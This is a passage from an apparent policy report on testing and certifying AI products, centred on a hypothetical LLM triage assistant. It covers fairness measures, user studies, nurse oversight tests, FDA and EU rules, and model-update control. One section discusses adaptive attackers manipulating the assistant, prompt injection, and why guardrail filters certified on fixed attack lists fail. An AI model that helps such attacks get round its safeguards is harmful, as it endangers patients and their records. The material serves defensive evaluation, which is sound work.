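Paired tests also miss bias that is already in the note. If nurses more often describe women in pain as "anxious", changing "woman" to "man" leaves the word "anxious" in place, and the assistant may treat both versions equally badly. Paired tests can also miss the effects of dialect, because the patient's own words reach the assistant only if the nurse quotes them. To find such effects, the laboratory has to compare failure rates among real patients from each group.

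### Fairness measures that conflict

The comparison between groups depends on the chosen measure. In this example, the assistant recognises urgent and non-urgent patients equally well in both age groups, but older patients have more emergencies:

| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Urgent patients | 300 | 100 |
| Urgent patients placed in an urgent category | 270 (90%) | 90 (90%) |
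| Non-urgent patients placed in an urgent category | 70 (10%) | 90 (10%) |
| Share of all patients placed in an urgent category | 34% | 18% |
| Share of those placements that are correct | 79% | 50% |

The assistant is fair if fairness means equal error rates, but not if it means that both groups get urgent categories equally often, or that an urgent category is equally reliable for both. It cannot satisfy all three definitions as long as one group has more emergencies and the assistant makes some errors of both kinds.

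For triage, the under-triage rate among urgent patients in each group seems the best choice, because it measures the most serious harm directly. Placing equal shares of both groups in urgent categories would make more older patients with emergencies wait or give priority to younger patients who don't need it. The case for equal shares is stronger in hiring, because nobody knows for certain which rejected applicants would have done the job well, and an employer's past decisions may be biased.

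A model can also be equally accurate for two groups and still treat them unequally. *LLMs on Trial* (2025), on the use of language models in court decisions, describes cases in which a model is biased by gender although its errors are equally large for men and women. Suppose an assistant places one man in ten an urgency category too high and one woman in ten a category too low. Its accuracy is 90% for both sexes, but only the misclassified women wait longer than they should.

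Somebody must then decide how large a difference between groups is acceptable. In 1978, US agencies adopted a rule of thumb for hiring that a group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. This rule would be far too lenient for rates of correct triage. If the assistant correctly places 98% of urgent men and 92% of urgent women, the ratio is 0.94 and the assistant passes, although it under-triages women at four times the rate of men. A limit on the difference in under-triage rates would be more suitable, but testing it requires large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between under-triage rates of 1% and 2%, a laboratory needs about 2,300 urgent patients in each group.

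Some deviations need not block a product. *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (Forster, Autischer and colleagues, 2026) proposes two kinds of limit for chatbots that interview job seekers and match them with jobs. Serious errors, such as a wrongly extracted skill, would stop a profile until somebody corrected them. Smaller deviations would be logged and would influence the fairness thresholds at the matching stage. The researchers would test the chatbot by replacing gendered expressions in interview transcripts, but they have not yet published results.

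The distinction is useful, but the proposal puts recurring differences between demographic groups in the second class. If the chatbot regularly extracted fewer skills from women than from men with the same experience, it would keep running and the differences would only be logged. A certifier should also set a threshold at which a recurring difference blocks the product.

### Attackers who adapt

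A patient might try to manipulate the triage assistant to be seen sooner, and a thief might try to get other patients' records from it. If the product blocks 99% of a fixed list of 2,000 attacks, that doesn't show it can block new ones, and the manufacturer may have trained it on the list.

A real attacker chooses the attack after seeing how the product responds, can try again and needs to succeed only once. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, an attacker who learns nothing from failures has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts, and one who does learn will do better.

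More statistics would not solve this. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) derives a bound on the share of attacks that an automated filter misses, but the proof assumes that future attacks come from the same distribution as the test attacks. Attackers break that assumption because they look for attacks the filter doesn't recognise.

Results from ordinary tests may not hold under attack either. When Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues put manipulative text in front of their prompts about professions, the average interval for unbiased answers fell to 22–42% for Mistral-7B but stayed at 92–100% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

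Under Common Criteria, an international framework used for products such as smart cards, security certifiers vouch for a product's resistance only to adaptive attackers up to a stated level. Evaluators try to break the product themselves, and they rate the difficulty of an attack by the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment it requires.

For the triage assistant, such a claim might read: "Two experienced testers with a nurse's access and the user manual, but not the prompt, worked for ten days and found no way to move an urgent patient into a non-urgent category." A hospital can compare these testers with the attackers it expects, and can see that the test did not cover an insider who knew the prompt.

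The approach fits language models less well than smart cards. An attack that took an expert two weeks to find may need no skill once someone publishes it, and it may work on many products built on the same foundation model. A novice can also use another language model to search for attacks, so lack of expertise or time is less of an obstacle. The outcome also depends on the testers, and a second team might find in an afternoon an attack that the first team missed. Because answers vary between runs, the scheme needs a rule for whether an attack that works once in 50 attempts counts as a success.

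A bounded claim is still much more informative than a pass rate against a fixed list. It should expire sooner than a smart card's certificate, and the laboratory should repeat its tests when attackers publish new methods. The manufacturer can also limit the damage from a successful attack. If ordinary code lets the model raise the urgency the nurse assigned but never lower it, an attacker can jump the queue but cannot directly move a heart attack patient to the back.

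### The draft cybersecurity standard

The draft European standard for this subject is CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence*, which went to enquiry in May 2026. It covers attacks on training data, models and confidentiality, as well as inputs that cause a model to make mistakes. It leaves conventional cybersecurity, such as protecting the hospital's network, to other standards. The catalogue gives 12 January 2027 as the standard's publication date.

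CEN-CENELEC state in the draft that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks and that the document doesn't guarantee protection against all attacks. When a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a provider may use another measure if it justifies the change in the technical documentation. This flexibility makes sense while methods are changing quickly, but assessors could disagree about what is reasonably attainable.

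The standard's table of contents lists adversarial testing, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, red-team testing and acceptance criteria, which is close to the structure of a bounded claim. But the part on acceptance criteria is less than a page long, and the part on threats to generative models, including language models, is only about a page. The standard is therefore unlikely to specify how many days of testing a triage assistant needs or how skilled the testers must be.

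Researchers seldom do such tests without being required to. *On the security and privacy of LLMs in Mobility* (Conti, Perinello and Salviati, 2026) reviewed 35 studies that used language models for tasks such as managing traffic and coordinating vehicles. Only one included even a partial assessment of vulnerabilities. Companies may test their products more thoroughly before sale than these researchers did, but a certifier can't count on finding an established testing practice to copy.

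## Tests with users and under real conditions

Tests on stored notes leave out the nurse who writes the notes and acts on the triage assistant's proposals. The assistant could categorise 99% of stored urgent notes correctly and still fail in a hospital. A nurse in a hurry might type "58F, nausea, obs normal" and omit the aching jaw. Another might see a correct category 2, think the patient looks well and change it to 4. A third, at the end of a night shift, might accept a wrong category that she would not have chosen herself.

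### Members of the public with medical chatbots

The best evidence on this gap comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). This randomised study put 1,298 adults in the UK in the role of patients between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions worth considering.

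The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 answers.

When given the full scenario directly, the models on average named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the participants using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

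Some of the relevant information never reached the models. They mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, well below their results on the full text. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts closely and found that 16 users had left important details out of their first message. Only seven of the 16 mentioned more symptoms later. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. When two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

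More information was lost between the models' replies and the participants' final lists. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. The participants' final lists were only slightly better, at 38.7%. People evidently couldn't tell the good suggestions from the bad ones. One explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

The usual substitutes for human testing would not have revealed the problem. The researchers gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The researchers then replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients did better than the real ones, and in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario they chose the right action either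 every time or never. The simulated patients' success at naming conditions was unrelated to that of the human participants. A certifier should therefore not accept simulated users in place of real ones until somebody has shown that the simulation predicts what people do with that type of product.

All three models are old, and current ones would do much better on the full text. Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether users would benefit from such gains. The participants were also healthy people paid £2.25 to act out a script, without the fear that comes with a real headache. A triage nurse should lose less information than they did, because she knows which symptoms matter and has the patient in front of her.

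### Professionals with AI advice

Medical training doesn't by itself ensure that people use AI assistance well. Bean and colleagues cite two studies in which doctors with AI assistance did worse than the AI alone. In Agarwal and colleagues (2023), radiologists read chest X-rays no better with assistance than without it. In Brodeur and colleagues (2024), physicians with a language model diagnosed only marginally better than physicians without one.

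These professionals failed to make full use of good advice. With the triage assistant, accepting bad advice is the more dangerous mistake, and an overall accuracy score doesn't distinguish between the two. A nurse who ignores the assistant and a nurse who always follows it could get similar scores, although they would need different remedies.

### Measuring how many errors the nurse catches

A manufacturer that relies on a nurse to catch the model's wrong proposals should have to test that safeguard like any other. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage and records whether the screener reacts.

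For triage, the test would measure how often a nurse moves an urgent patient out of category 4 or 5 after the assistant has wrongly proposed one of those categories. The laboratory can't add fictional patients to a real queue, because the nurse examines every patient before typing the note. It could instead run simulated shifts with video recordings of patients and their vital signs.

As with runtime checks, the wrong proposals should be errors the assistant has actually made, not easy ones such as category 5 for an unconscious patient. Errors should also be rare, since nurses who find that every fifth proposal is wrong will soon check everything. But at a realistic error rate of 2%, the laboratory would need 10,000 urgent patients to get 200 wrong proposals. As a compromise, 20 nurses could each triage 200 urgent patients, ten of them with wrong proposals (5%), mixed with non-urgent patients.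 At three minutes per patient, the urgent ones alone would take each nurse ten hours. The laboratory could vary the error rate between nurses to see whether they catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer.

The minimum share of errors that nurses must catch depends on how many the hospital can tolerate. Suppose the assistant under-triages 2% of urgent patients and the hospital wants at most 0.5% after the nurse's review. The nurses must then catch at least 75% of the wrong proposals. If they catch 164 of 200, or 82%, the 95% interval runs from about 77% to 87% and the product seems to pass. But some nurses are more careful than others, so the ten results from each nurse are correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, which lowers the bottom of the interval to just under 75%, and the product fails.

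Nurses can also make a correct proposal worse. Let *a* be the share of urgent patients whom the assistant under-triages, *c* the share of those errors that nurses catch, and *o* the share of correctly placed urgent patients whom nurses move to a non-urgent category. The under-triage rate after review is

a(1 − c) + (1 − a)o

| Assistant's rate (*a*) | Errors caught (*c*) | Correct proposals lowered (*o*) | Rate after review |
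|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 75% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 2% | 75% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 25% | 0.5% | 2.0% |

In the last row, the nurses' review has no net benefit. A test that counted only the caught errors would miss the damage from the lowered ones.

The laboratory also needs a second group of nurses who triage the same patients without the assistant. In the example, nurses missed 18% of the urgent patients for whom they saw a wrong proposal. If the second group missed 17% of these patients, they were hard to recognise even without the assistant. If it missed 5%, the wrong proposals misled the nurses in another 13% of cases, which is automation bias. With a third group, the laboratory could test whether nurses catch more errors when they choose a category before seeing the assistant's.

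Nurses who have just started using the assistant will probably check its answers more closely than nurses who have seen it be right for six months. The test should therefore include some experienced users as soon as there are any.

### Benchmarking in the FDA's competency assessment

The FDA's discussion paper, which is not guidance, contains the most detailed official plan for combining bench tests with tests in practice. The agency reasons that nobody can test every input, just as nobody tests a doctor on every possible patient. Its proposed "competency-based" assessment would start with benchmarking, in which testers run the finished device through many non-clinical tests, and then move to clinical confirmation.

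Innolitics lists ten elements of benchmarking. The manufacturer would choose among them according to the device's purpose and risk. The last column shows how they apply to the triage assistant.

| Element | What the tests would probe | Example for triage |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | Slow escalation, false reassurance, errors in both directions | The jaw pain appears only in a second entry |
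| Staying within scope | Prompt injection, emotional pressure, drift over several turns, needless refusals | The nurse asks about aspirin |
| Calibration and deferral | False confidence about disputed or outdated information | A note fits two categories equally well |
| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, contraindications, special populations | A pregnant woman has a severe headache |
| Gathering and analysing information | Missing follow-up questions, premature conclusions | The blood pressure is missing |
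| Quantities | Doses, unit conversions, implausible values | The nurse types a pulse of 800 |
| Communication | Health literacy, empathy, coercive language, automation bias | The reasons make a doubtful category sound certain |
| Robustness | Repeated runs, paraphrases, order of the input, long conversations | "58F" replaces "58-year-old woman" |
| Subgroups | Demographic groups, dialects, accents, literacy | The patient is over 80 |
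| Agentic skills | Planning within limits, noticing tool errors, human checkpoints | A tool returns another patient's blood results |

Whoever grades the answers should be independent of both the manufacturer and the foundation model's developer, and the FDA would apply this to automated graders too. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that outside bodies might run some of the tests or maintain the datasets. If several manufacturers used the same tests, assessors could compare their products. They cannot compare Prof. Valmed and UpDoc using the published evidence.

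Automation bias seems out of place in this list because it is a tendency of users. A bench test can at most reveal wording that is likely to encourage it.

### Clinical confirmation

The FDA acknowledges that benchmarking may not show how a device performs in real use. It describes five methods of clinical confirmation, which Innolitics arranges by increasing rigour and exposure of patients. For the triage assistant, they would work roughly like this:

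| Method | What goes in | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | Stored notes from real patients, with synthetic ones where data are scarce | Wrong categories, including for uncommon complaints | How nurses write and decide once they have the assistant |
| Shadow deployment | Live notes, with proposals that staff can't see | Wrong categories, delays, empty fields, new abbreviations | Whether nurses accept or reject the proposals |
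| Standardised patients | Trained actors whom nurses triage with the assistant | Omitted symptoms, misread proposals, accepted errors | Complaints outside the script and signs that actors can't imitate |
| Clinician adjudication | Real cases and the assistant's answers, which clinicians judge blinded or unblinded | Unsound reasons and answers with no single correct version | Mistakes the clinicians share, and effects on care |
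| Prospective study | Real patients whose nurses use the assistant, sometimes in a randomised comparison | Changes in waiting times, treatment and harm | Rare harms, unless the study is very large |

Shadow deployment is attractive because it uses current patients without putting them at risk. A hospital with 10,000 urgent patients a year would supply the 299 cases needed for a 1% limit in about eleven days, but a sample taken in June would miss flu season. The notes may also change after launch, because nurses who know that software will read them may write more carefully or leave out whatever they think it doesn't need.

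The order of the methods could mislead a manufacturer. It could complete retrospective evaluation, shadow deployment and adjudication of stored answers without a nurse responding to a single proposal, and so learn nothing about the failures that Bean and colleagues found. For any product whose safety depends on a person's review, a certification scheme should require tests with actors, simulated shifts or a prospective study, however good the other results are.

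According to Innolitics, the FDA says that some devices may not need a prospective study. Skipping one is sensible for a product that explains a rash cream. For the triage assistant, simulated shifts could show whether nurses catch enough errors, but only a prospective study could show whether more over-triage makes other patients wait too long.

When there is no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician. The choice can change the result. If the median nurse under-triages 4% of the patients the panel considers urgent, an assistant that under-triages 3% does better than the nurse but may still fall far short of the panel's standard. Lenz finds the five methods reasonable and familiar from other devices, and expects sample sizes and statistical analysis to be the difficult part.

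### The comparison with doctors

The FDA takes the idea from proposals to regulate generative AI somewhat like physicians. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating genAI devices* quotes the agency's summary of two studies that recommend an approach based on medical training, licensing exams, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting. RAPS's *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI* describes one proposal in which either the FDA or a new public-private board could certify these tools and later withdraw the certificate.

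A medical licensing exam tests a small sample of medicine, and the public accepts it because people's abilities tend to go together. A doctor who can explain heart attacks in an exam will nearly always recognise one described in slightly different words. Language models' abilities don't go together as reliably. Kelly and colleagues found that models often failed on just one of four versions of an easy question. In Bean and colleagues' study, models' exam scores did not predict how well participants would do when using them. A junior doctor also knows to call a supervisor when a case seems strange, while an AI assistant does so only if its makers have built in that option and it works.

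In a related objection, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, rejects broad claims of "competency" in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It wants tests of the specific tasks a device performs, such as gathering information or recognising when to escalate. The FDA's proposal already partly meets this request, because it would test the finished device for its intended purpose. The comparison with doctors is useful for planning a sequence of tests, but it doesn't justify assuming that a device that does well on one task will do well on another.

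Lenz objects that benchmarking and clinical confirmation "essentially describe verification and validation". Engineers use "verification" for checking that a product meets its specification and "validation" for checking that it meets its users' needs. She wonders whether new names will add clarity or confusion, especially for manufacturers that must document a generative function alongside conventional ones. She is largely right about the names, but the lists of elements and methods are still helpful because they include specific steps, such as checking for false confidence and hiring actors, that the instruction "validate the device" leaves out.

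### Comments on the proposal

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments with widely differing advice.

In *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, Vaidya (2026) writes that healthcare providers want manufacturers to be responsible for safety and performance, because manufacturers are best placed to evaluate their tools. This is true of the model and the prompts, but testing how nurses respond requires nurses, so hospitals will have to take part. If manufacturers do become responsible, they will also find it harder to cite the nurse's review as a safeguard without having measured how well it works.

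The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks the FDA for examples of when shadow deployment provides enough evidence. It also opposes treating products for patients as riskier by default, and wants the risk rating to consider any human reviewer and their qualifications. Bean and colleagues' results support the FDA's concern about patients' ability to judge the answers. The Chamber's argument is reasonable for a product with a reviewer if the manufacturer shows how many errors the reviewer catches.

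Some lawyers question whether the FDA has authority over devices that can do a doctor's work, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. If they are right, part of the plan may need new legislation.

### Fabricated content in clinical notes

The UK medicines and devices regulator works through such questions with manufacturers in its own programme, the AI Airlock, which includes the note-writing software TORTUS. Such software can add a symptom that nobody mentioned, and testers have to choose a unit for measuring this.

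If 100 draft notes contain 20 statements each, and ten of the 2,000 statements are fabricated, all in the same four notes, the fabrication rate is 0.5% of statements or 4% of notes. Both rates give an invented penicillin allergy the same weight as a trivial invented detail, such as a cup of tea, so the tester should also rate the possible harm. The tester should count omissions separately, because a note can leave out a patient's aching jaw without stating anything false.

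The clinician's review also needs its own test. The laboratory could give clinicians drafts with known fabrications, taken from the product's real errors, and count how many remain in the notes they approve. The clinicians should first attend or watch the consultation, because they can't spot an invented symptom from the draft alone.

### Field tests outside medicine

The EU AI Act also provides for trials under real conditions in other areas. Article 60 allows the provider of an Annex III product to test it before sale for up to six months, extendable once by another six, if the national authority approves the test plan. Participants must normally give informed consent, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the product's output. The article regulates how to run the trial safely but lets the provider decide what to measure.

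New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group. The comparison can reveal unequal results, but it doesn't test whether recruiters notice when the tool wrongly rejects someone.

Seeded errors would work in hiring too. A laboratory could give recruiters 200 applications ranked by the product, including ten from well-qualified applicants whom the product had wrongly ranked near the bottom, and count how many of the ten the recruiters find. Recruiters who never open the applications at the bottom would find none. A shadow deployment would be less informative in hiring than in a hospital, because employers seldom learn whether a rejection was a mistake.

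Testing is easier in public offices when the law determines the correct answer. Experienced caseworkers could establish in advance which benefit claims are valid, and the laboratory could measure how often other caseworkers follow the product's recommendation to refuse a valid claim. The test should use realistic time limits, since a caseworker with two minutes per claim will probably catch fewer errors than one with twenty.

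## Keeping a certificate valid when the model changes

The triage assistant's test results, including those from simulated shifts with nurses, apply to one configuration during one period. A certificate may last several years, and few parts of the configuration will stay the same that long.

### What changes after certification

The foundation model is the part of the product that the manufacturer controls least. The supplier may update the model behind a label such as "latest", or adjust its own filters without changing the version's name. OpenAI and Anthropic also withdraw old models when they release new ones (Giese, 2026, *Early Lessons on What It Takes to Get a Generative AI-Enabled Medical*). In 2025, Anthropic promised customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. That may be enough time to move an ordinary chatbot to a new version, but certifying Prof.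 Valmed took 18 months. A manufacturer could avoid forced retirements by running a model with downloadable weights on its own servers, though that model might be less accurate.

Other changes come from the manufacturer and the hospitals. A developer may edit the prompt after a complaint, tighten a filter or load a new edition of the triage protocol. Nurses who checked every proposal in the first month may check few in the seventh. If a neighbouring hospital closes its emergency department, the assistant may suddenly get many more patients over 80, and its failure rate can rise even though the software is the same.

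A new model version can break a product without being worse. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the newer version put formatting marks around the code. The model's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite numbers also fell, from 84% to 51%. Both versions are obsolete, but the formatting problem could occur with any model. If the triage software expects an answer to begin with "Category 2", it may fail when a better model begins with a polite sentence.

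### When EU law requires a new assessment

Article 43 of the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose.

Letting the assistant triage children would clearly qualify. A new model version is a harder case. If the manufacturer's tests show that under-triage is still within the limit, the manufacturer can argue that compliance is unaffected and that no new assessment is due. The company that ranks CVs could make the same argument, and no outside body would check it. The triage assistant's manufacturer has less freedom, because the medical device rules set a lower threshold. For a class III device, the notified body must approve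 changes that *could* affect safety and performance, and a new foundation model obviously could.

The Act also exempts changes from counting as substantial modifications if the provider determines them in advance and describes them in the technical documentation at the initial assessment. Article 43 applies this exemption only to systems that "continue to learn" after sale. Most language model products don't, because their makers replace one fixed model with another. But the definition in Article 3 excludes any change that the provider planned in the initial assessment, so planned replacements probably qualify too. A manufacturer should confirm this reading with its notified body before relying on it.

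A hospital that substantially modifies the assistant, for example by extending it to children, becomes its provider under Article 25 and takes on the provider's duties. Products already on sale when the high-risk rules take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly, so a supplier might end a product's exemption by retiring the model it uses.

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data throughout the product's life. Article 73 requires it to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of learning of them, or 10 days if someone has died. For medical devices, the Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, such as discrimination, because the device rules already cover deaths and injuries.

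### Change control plans in the United States

The American counterpart is the predetermined change control plan, which UpDoc already has. The manufacturer describes in the plan the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what risks they carry. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve such plans, but Covington dates the first ones to 2020. This suggests that the FDA may also develop its practice for generative products through individual decisions before it issues any guidance.

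The FDA's guidance on these plans covers AI devices in general. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the FDA asks manufacturers to say how they will inform users of a change, how often they will monitor performance, what result will trigger action and how they will roll a change back. A manufacturer can easily restore an earlier prompt but cannot go back to a model that the supplier has switched off.

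There may be no authorised plan yet for replacing a language model. UpDoc's plan doesn't list that change, and a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any generative AI device. That statement is hard to reconcile with UpDoc's account of its product, unless the agency doesn't consider the app a generative device despite its language model.

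The FDA is considering several levels of control over changes to generative products. Arnold & Porter explain that the lightest would only require the manufacturer to record the change in its quality management system, while the strictest would require authorisation before the change is made. The agency has not said which level would apply to a new foundation model.

### A plan for the triage assistant

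A short plan might look like this, with limits chosen only as examples. A "too-low category" is any category less urgent than the reference one, such as category 3 for a patient who belongs in category 2.

| Change | Test | Limit | If the test fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer version of the same supplier's model | Certified and new versions on notes about the same 2,470 urgent patients | With 95% confidence, too-low categories rise by less than one percentage point; at most 37 patients in category 4 or 5 | Keep the old version, or triage by hand if the supplier has withdrawn it |
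| Edited prompt or filter | The same | The same | Restore the previous text |
| New edition of the triage protocol | The same, after doctors update the reference categories | The same | Suspend the assistant until a version passes |
| Stricter blood pressure rule | Every boundary value, then notes about 1,000 non-urgent patients | No boundary errors; at most 20 more patients over-triaged | Restore the previous rule |
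| Unannounced change by the supplier | 300 stored notes every night | At most 6 answers differ from the stored ones | Triage by hand until the full test is complete |

Any other change, including a different supplier, another language or software that itself moves patients in the queue, would need a new assessment. The limit of 37 patients keeps the assistant's under-triage rate below 2% with 95% confidence. If a new version writes noticeably more persuasive reasons, the manufacturer should also repeat the test of how many errors nurses catch.

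Each update must be compared with the version the notified body certified. If each could be one point worse than the last, five updates could make the model five points worse. Nobody can run the certified model on new notes once the supplier withdraws it, so the laboratory should record the model's answers on a large reserve of notes before then. A hospital with 10,000 urgent patients a year would need about 90 days to supply notes for 2,470 of them, so a laboratory that started collecting when it received 60 days' notice of the withdrawal would finish too late.

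### Comparing two versions on the same patients

Running both versions on the same notes takes far fewer patients than testing each on its own sample. Notes that both versions get right, or both get wrong, cancel out of the comparison. Only the notes on which exactly one version is right affect the difference. If *d* is the share of such notes and δ is the tolerated loss, the number of cases is about

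n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / δ² = 6.18 × 0.04 / 0.01² ≈ 2,470

for 4% disagreement and a tolerated loss of one percentage point. The 1.645 limits the risk of accepting a version that is a full point worse to 5%. The 0.842 gives a version that is exactly as good as the old one an 80% chance of passing. If both versions made errors on 3% of notes, separate samples would have to include about 3,600 patients for each version.

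A result might look like this:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 2,346 | 50 |
| Old version wrong | 48 | 26 |

The old version's error rate is 3.0% and the new one's is 3.1%. The upper 95% limit on the increase is 0.74 percentage points, so the new version passes this part of the test. But it corrects 48 of the old version's errors and makes 50 new ones. The corrected errors may have been patients placed in category 3 instead of 2, while the new errors may include a dozen heart attacks placed in category 5. Nurses who have learned where the old version tends to make mistakes will also look for the new version's mistakes in the wrong places. Doctors should therefore read every new error before the manufacturer releases the version, and the limit on categories 4 and 5 has to apply separately.

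A tolerated loss of one percentage point is also generous for a good product, because if the assistant errs on only 1% of notes, its error rate could double. Reducing the tolerance to a quarter of a point, with 1% disagreement, raises the number of cases needed to about 9,900.

This method works because the assistant answers one note at a time. In a conversation, a new model's first reply changes what the user says next, so a laboratory can't simply replay an old transcript. Giese expects that major updates to conversational products may need new studies with people, though manufacturers can reuse fixed tests of individual components.

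Reusing the same notes gradually makes the results too favourable. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good prompts on the 2,470 notes and submits the one with the best score. If any two prompts disagree on 4% of notes, the winner will look about half a point better than it is, which is half of the tolerated loss. The laboratory can reduce this bias by telling the manufacturer only whether a version passed and by limiting attempts. It still has to replace notes regularly, because patients and abbreviations also change.

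### What surveillance can miss

American quality rules require manufacturers to verify a device again when they change its design, but Lenz points out that a generative product's performance may drift without any separate design change. The FDA's discussion paper suggests periodic benchmarks, clinician reviews of real cases, and alarms for drift. Incident reports provide further evidence.

Rerunning a benchmark is the cheapest way to detect an unannounced model update. In 2024, Innolitics proposed a nightly test that would raise an alarm if more than six of 300 stored answers changed from one night to the next. If two answers normally change, this limit would cause fewer than two false alarms a year. An update that changed 4% of answers would trigger the alarm on the first night about 95% of the time, but one that affected only one note in a thousand would almost certainly go unnoticed. The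 test would also miss any change in the nurses or the patients, because the stored notes stay the same.

Clinicians who review real cases can notice new kinds of patients, but random samples contain few serious failures. If a tenth of patients are urgent and the assistant under-triages 2% of them, reviewers who read 100 random cases a month would find one under-triaged patient every five months on average. They would find more by choosing patients the assistant called non-urgent who were later admitted or came back within three days. They also need the hospital record, because category 4 will look right if the note omits the aching jaw.

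A drift alarm monitors statistics such as the length of notes or the share of patients in each category. It needs no doctors, and it would quickly detect that a hospital had begun pasting in whole referral letters. But it is poor at detecting under-triage, the failure that matters most in triage. In a department with 1,000 patients a week, 60% of them normally in category 4 or 5, an alarm set at three standard deviations would go off only if that share moved by about 4.6 points. If the under-triage rate among the department's 100 urgent patients jumped from 2% to 10%, the share would rise by only 0.8 points, too little to trigger the alarm. A flu outbreak might well trigger it.

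Incident reports cover real harm, including harm that nobody thought to test for, but they are made only after a patient has been harmed and someone has connected the harm to the assistant.

The methods therefore complement each other. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real World Performance of AI Enabled Medical Devices* gives the example of an imaging company that combines automatic drift alerts with periodic review by radiologists. According to Innolitics, the FDA is also asking whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring. A supervisory agent built on the same foundation model as the assistant would be a bad choice because one update could change both.

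Who should do this work is still disputed. MedTech Dive reports that when the FDA asked for views on monitoring AI devices, patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the reporting, and device companies opposed universal new requirements. For the triage assistant, the manufacturer has the model's logs and the hospital has records of the patients' outcomes, so neither can measure under-triage alone.

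### Less evidence before approval in exchange for closer monitoring

Innolitics considers the most important idea in the FDA's discussion paper to be the question of whether companies could provide less evidence before approval in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. A study before approval measures one model version on one population, months before launch, and the company must pay for it before it has any revenue. Monitoring can reveal failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells regulatory services to such companies, so it has an interest in lighter submissions, but it is right about the limits of a single early study, because the results no longer describe the current product after the first forced change of model.

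One objection is that patients bear the extra uncertainty. Demonstrating a low failure rate takes as many urgent patients after approval as before, but the failures now happen in real care. Ordinary monitoring would also miss many of these failures. Giese expects the FDA to require monitoring routinely but says it is unclear how the agency would enforce it. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should ensure their products continue to work well, but that in her experience this is "not always happening".

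The FDA's guidance on weighing benefits and risks already allows data collected after approval to settle remaining questions about effectiveness. Lenz's remark about the agency's reluctance to make such exchanges is based on one law firm's experience, not on a count of decisions. The Software Precertification Pilot, a broader attempt, ran from 2017 to 2022 with nine companies. It explored lighter review for software from companies with a good record, combined with monitoring of the software in use. The FDA concluded that such a system would need new legislation.

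The exchange makes most sense for questions that testers can answer only by observing the product in use, such as whether nurses become less careful after six months. There is little reason to make it for the assistant's under-triage rate, because a laboratory can measure that on stored notes and in shadow deployment without exposing anyone to a wrong proposal.

### Supplier updates and the TEMPO pilot

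The FDA is already trying a version of this exchange in its *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025). It invites manufacturers to offer certain devices without prior authorisation, within a Medicare programme that ties payment to patients' results. In return, the manufacturers collect data on real use, share it with the agency and later apply for authorisation. The FDA suggests that they propose performance goals, a statistical plan and interim reports, for example every six months. It expects to select up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas.

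The FDA selected the first participant, the glucose sensor company Dexcom, in July 2026, and had selected four by August, according to MedTech Dive. Giese infers from the selection that the FDA found enough clinical evidence to let the devices onto the market, but *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (FDA, 2026) says that the agency has not yet evaluated the devices' effectiveness for these uses.

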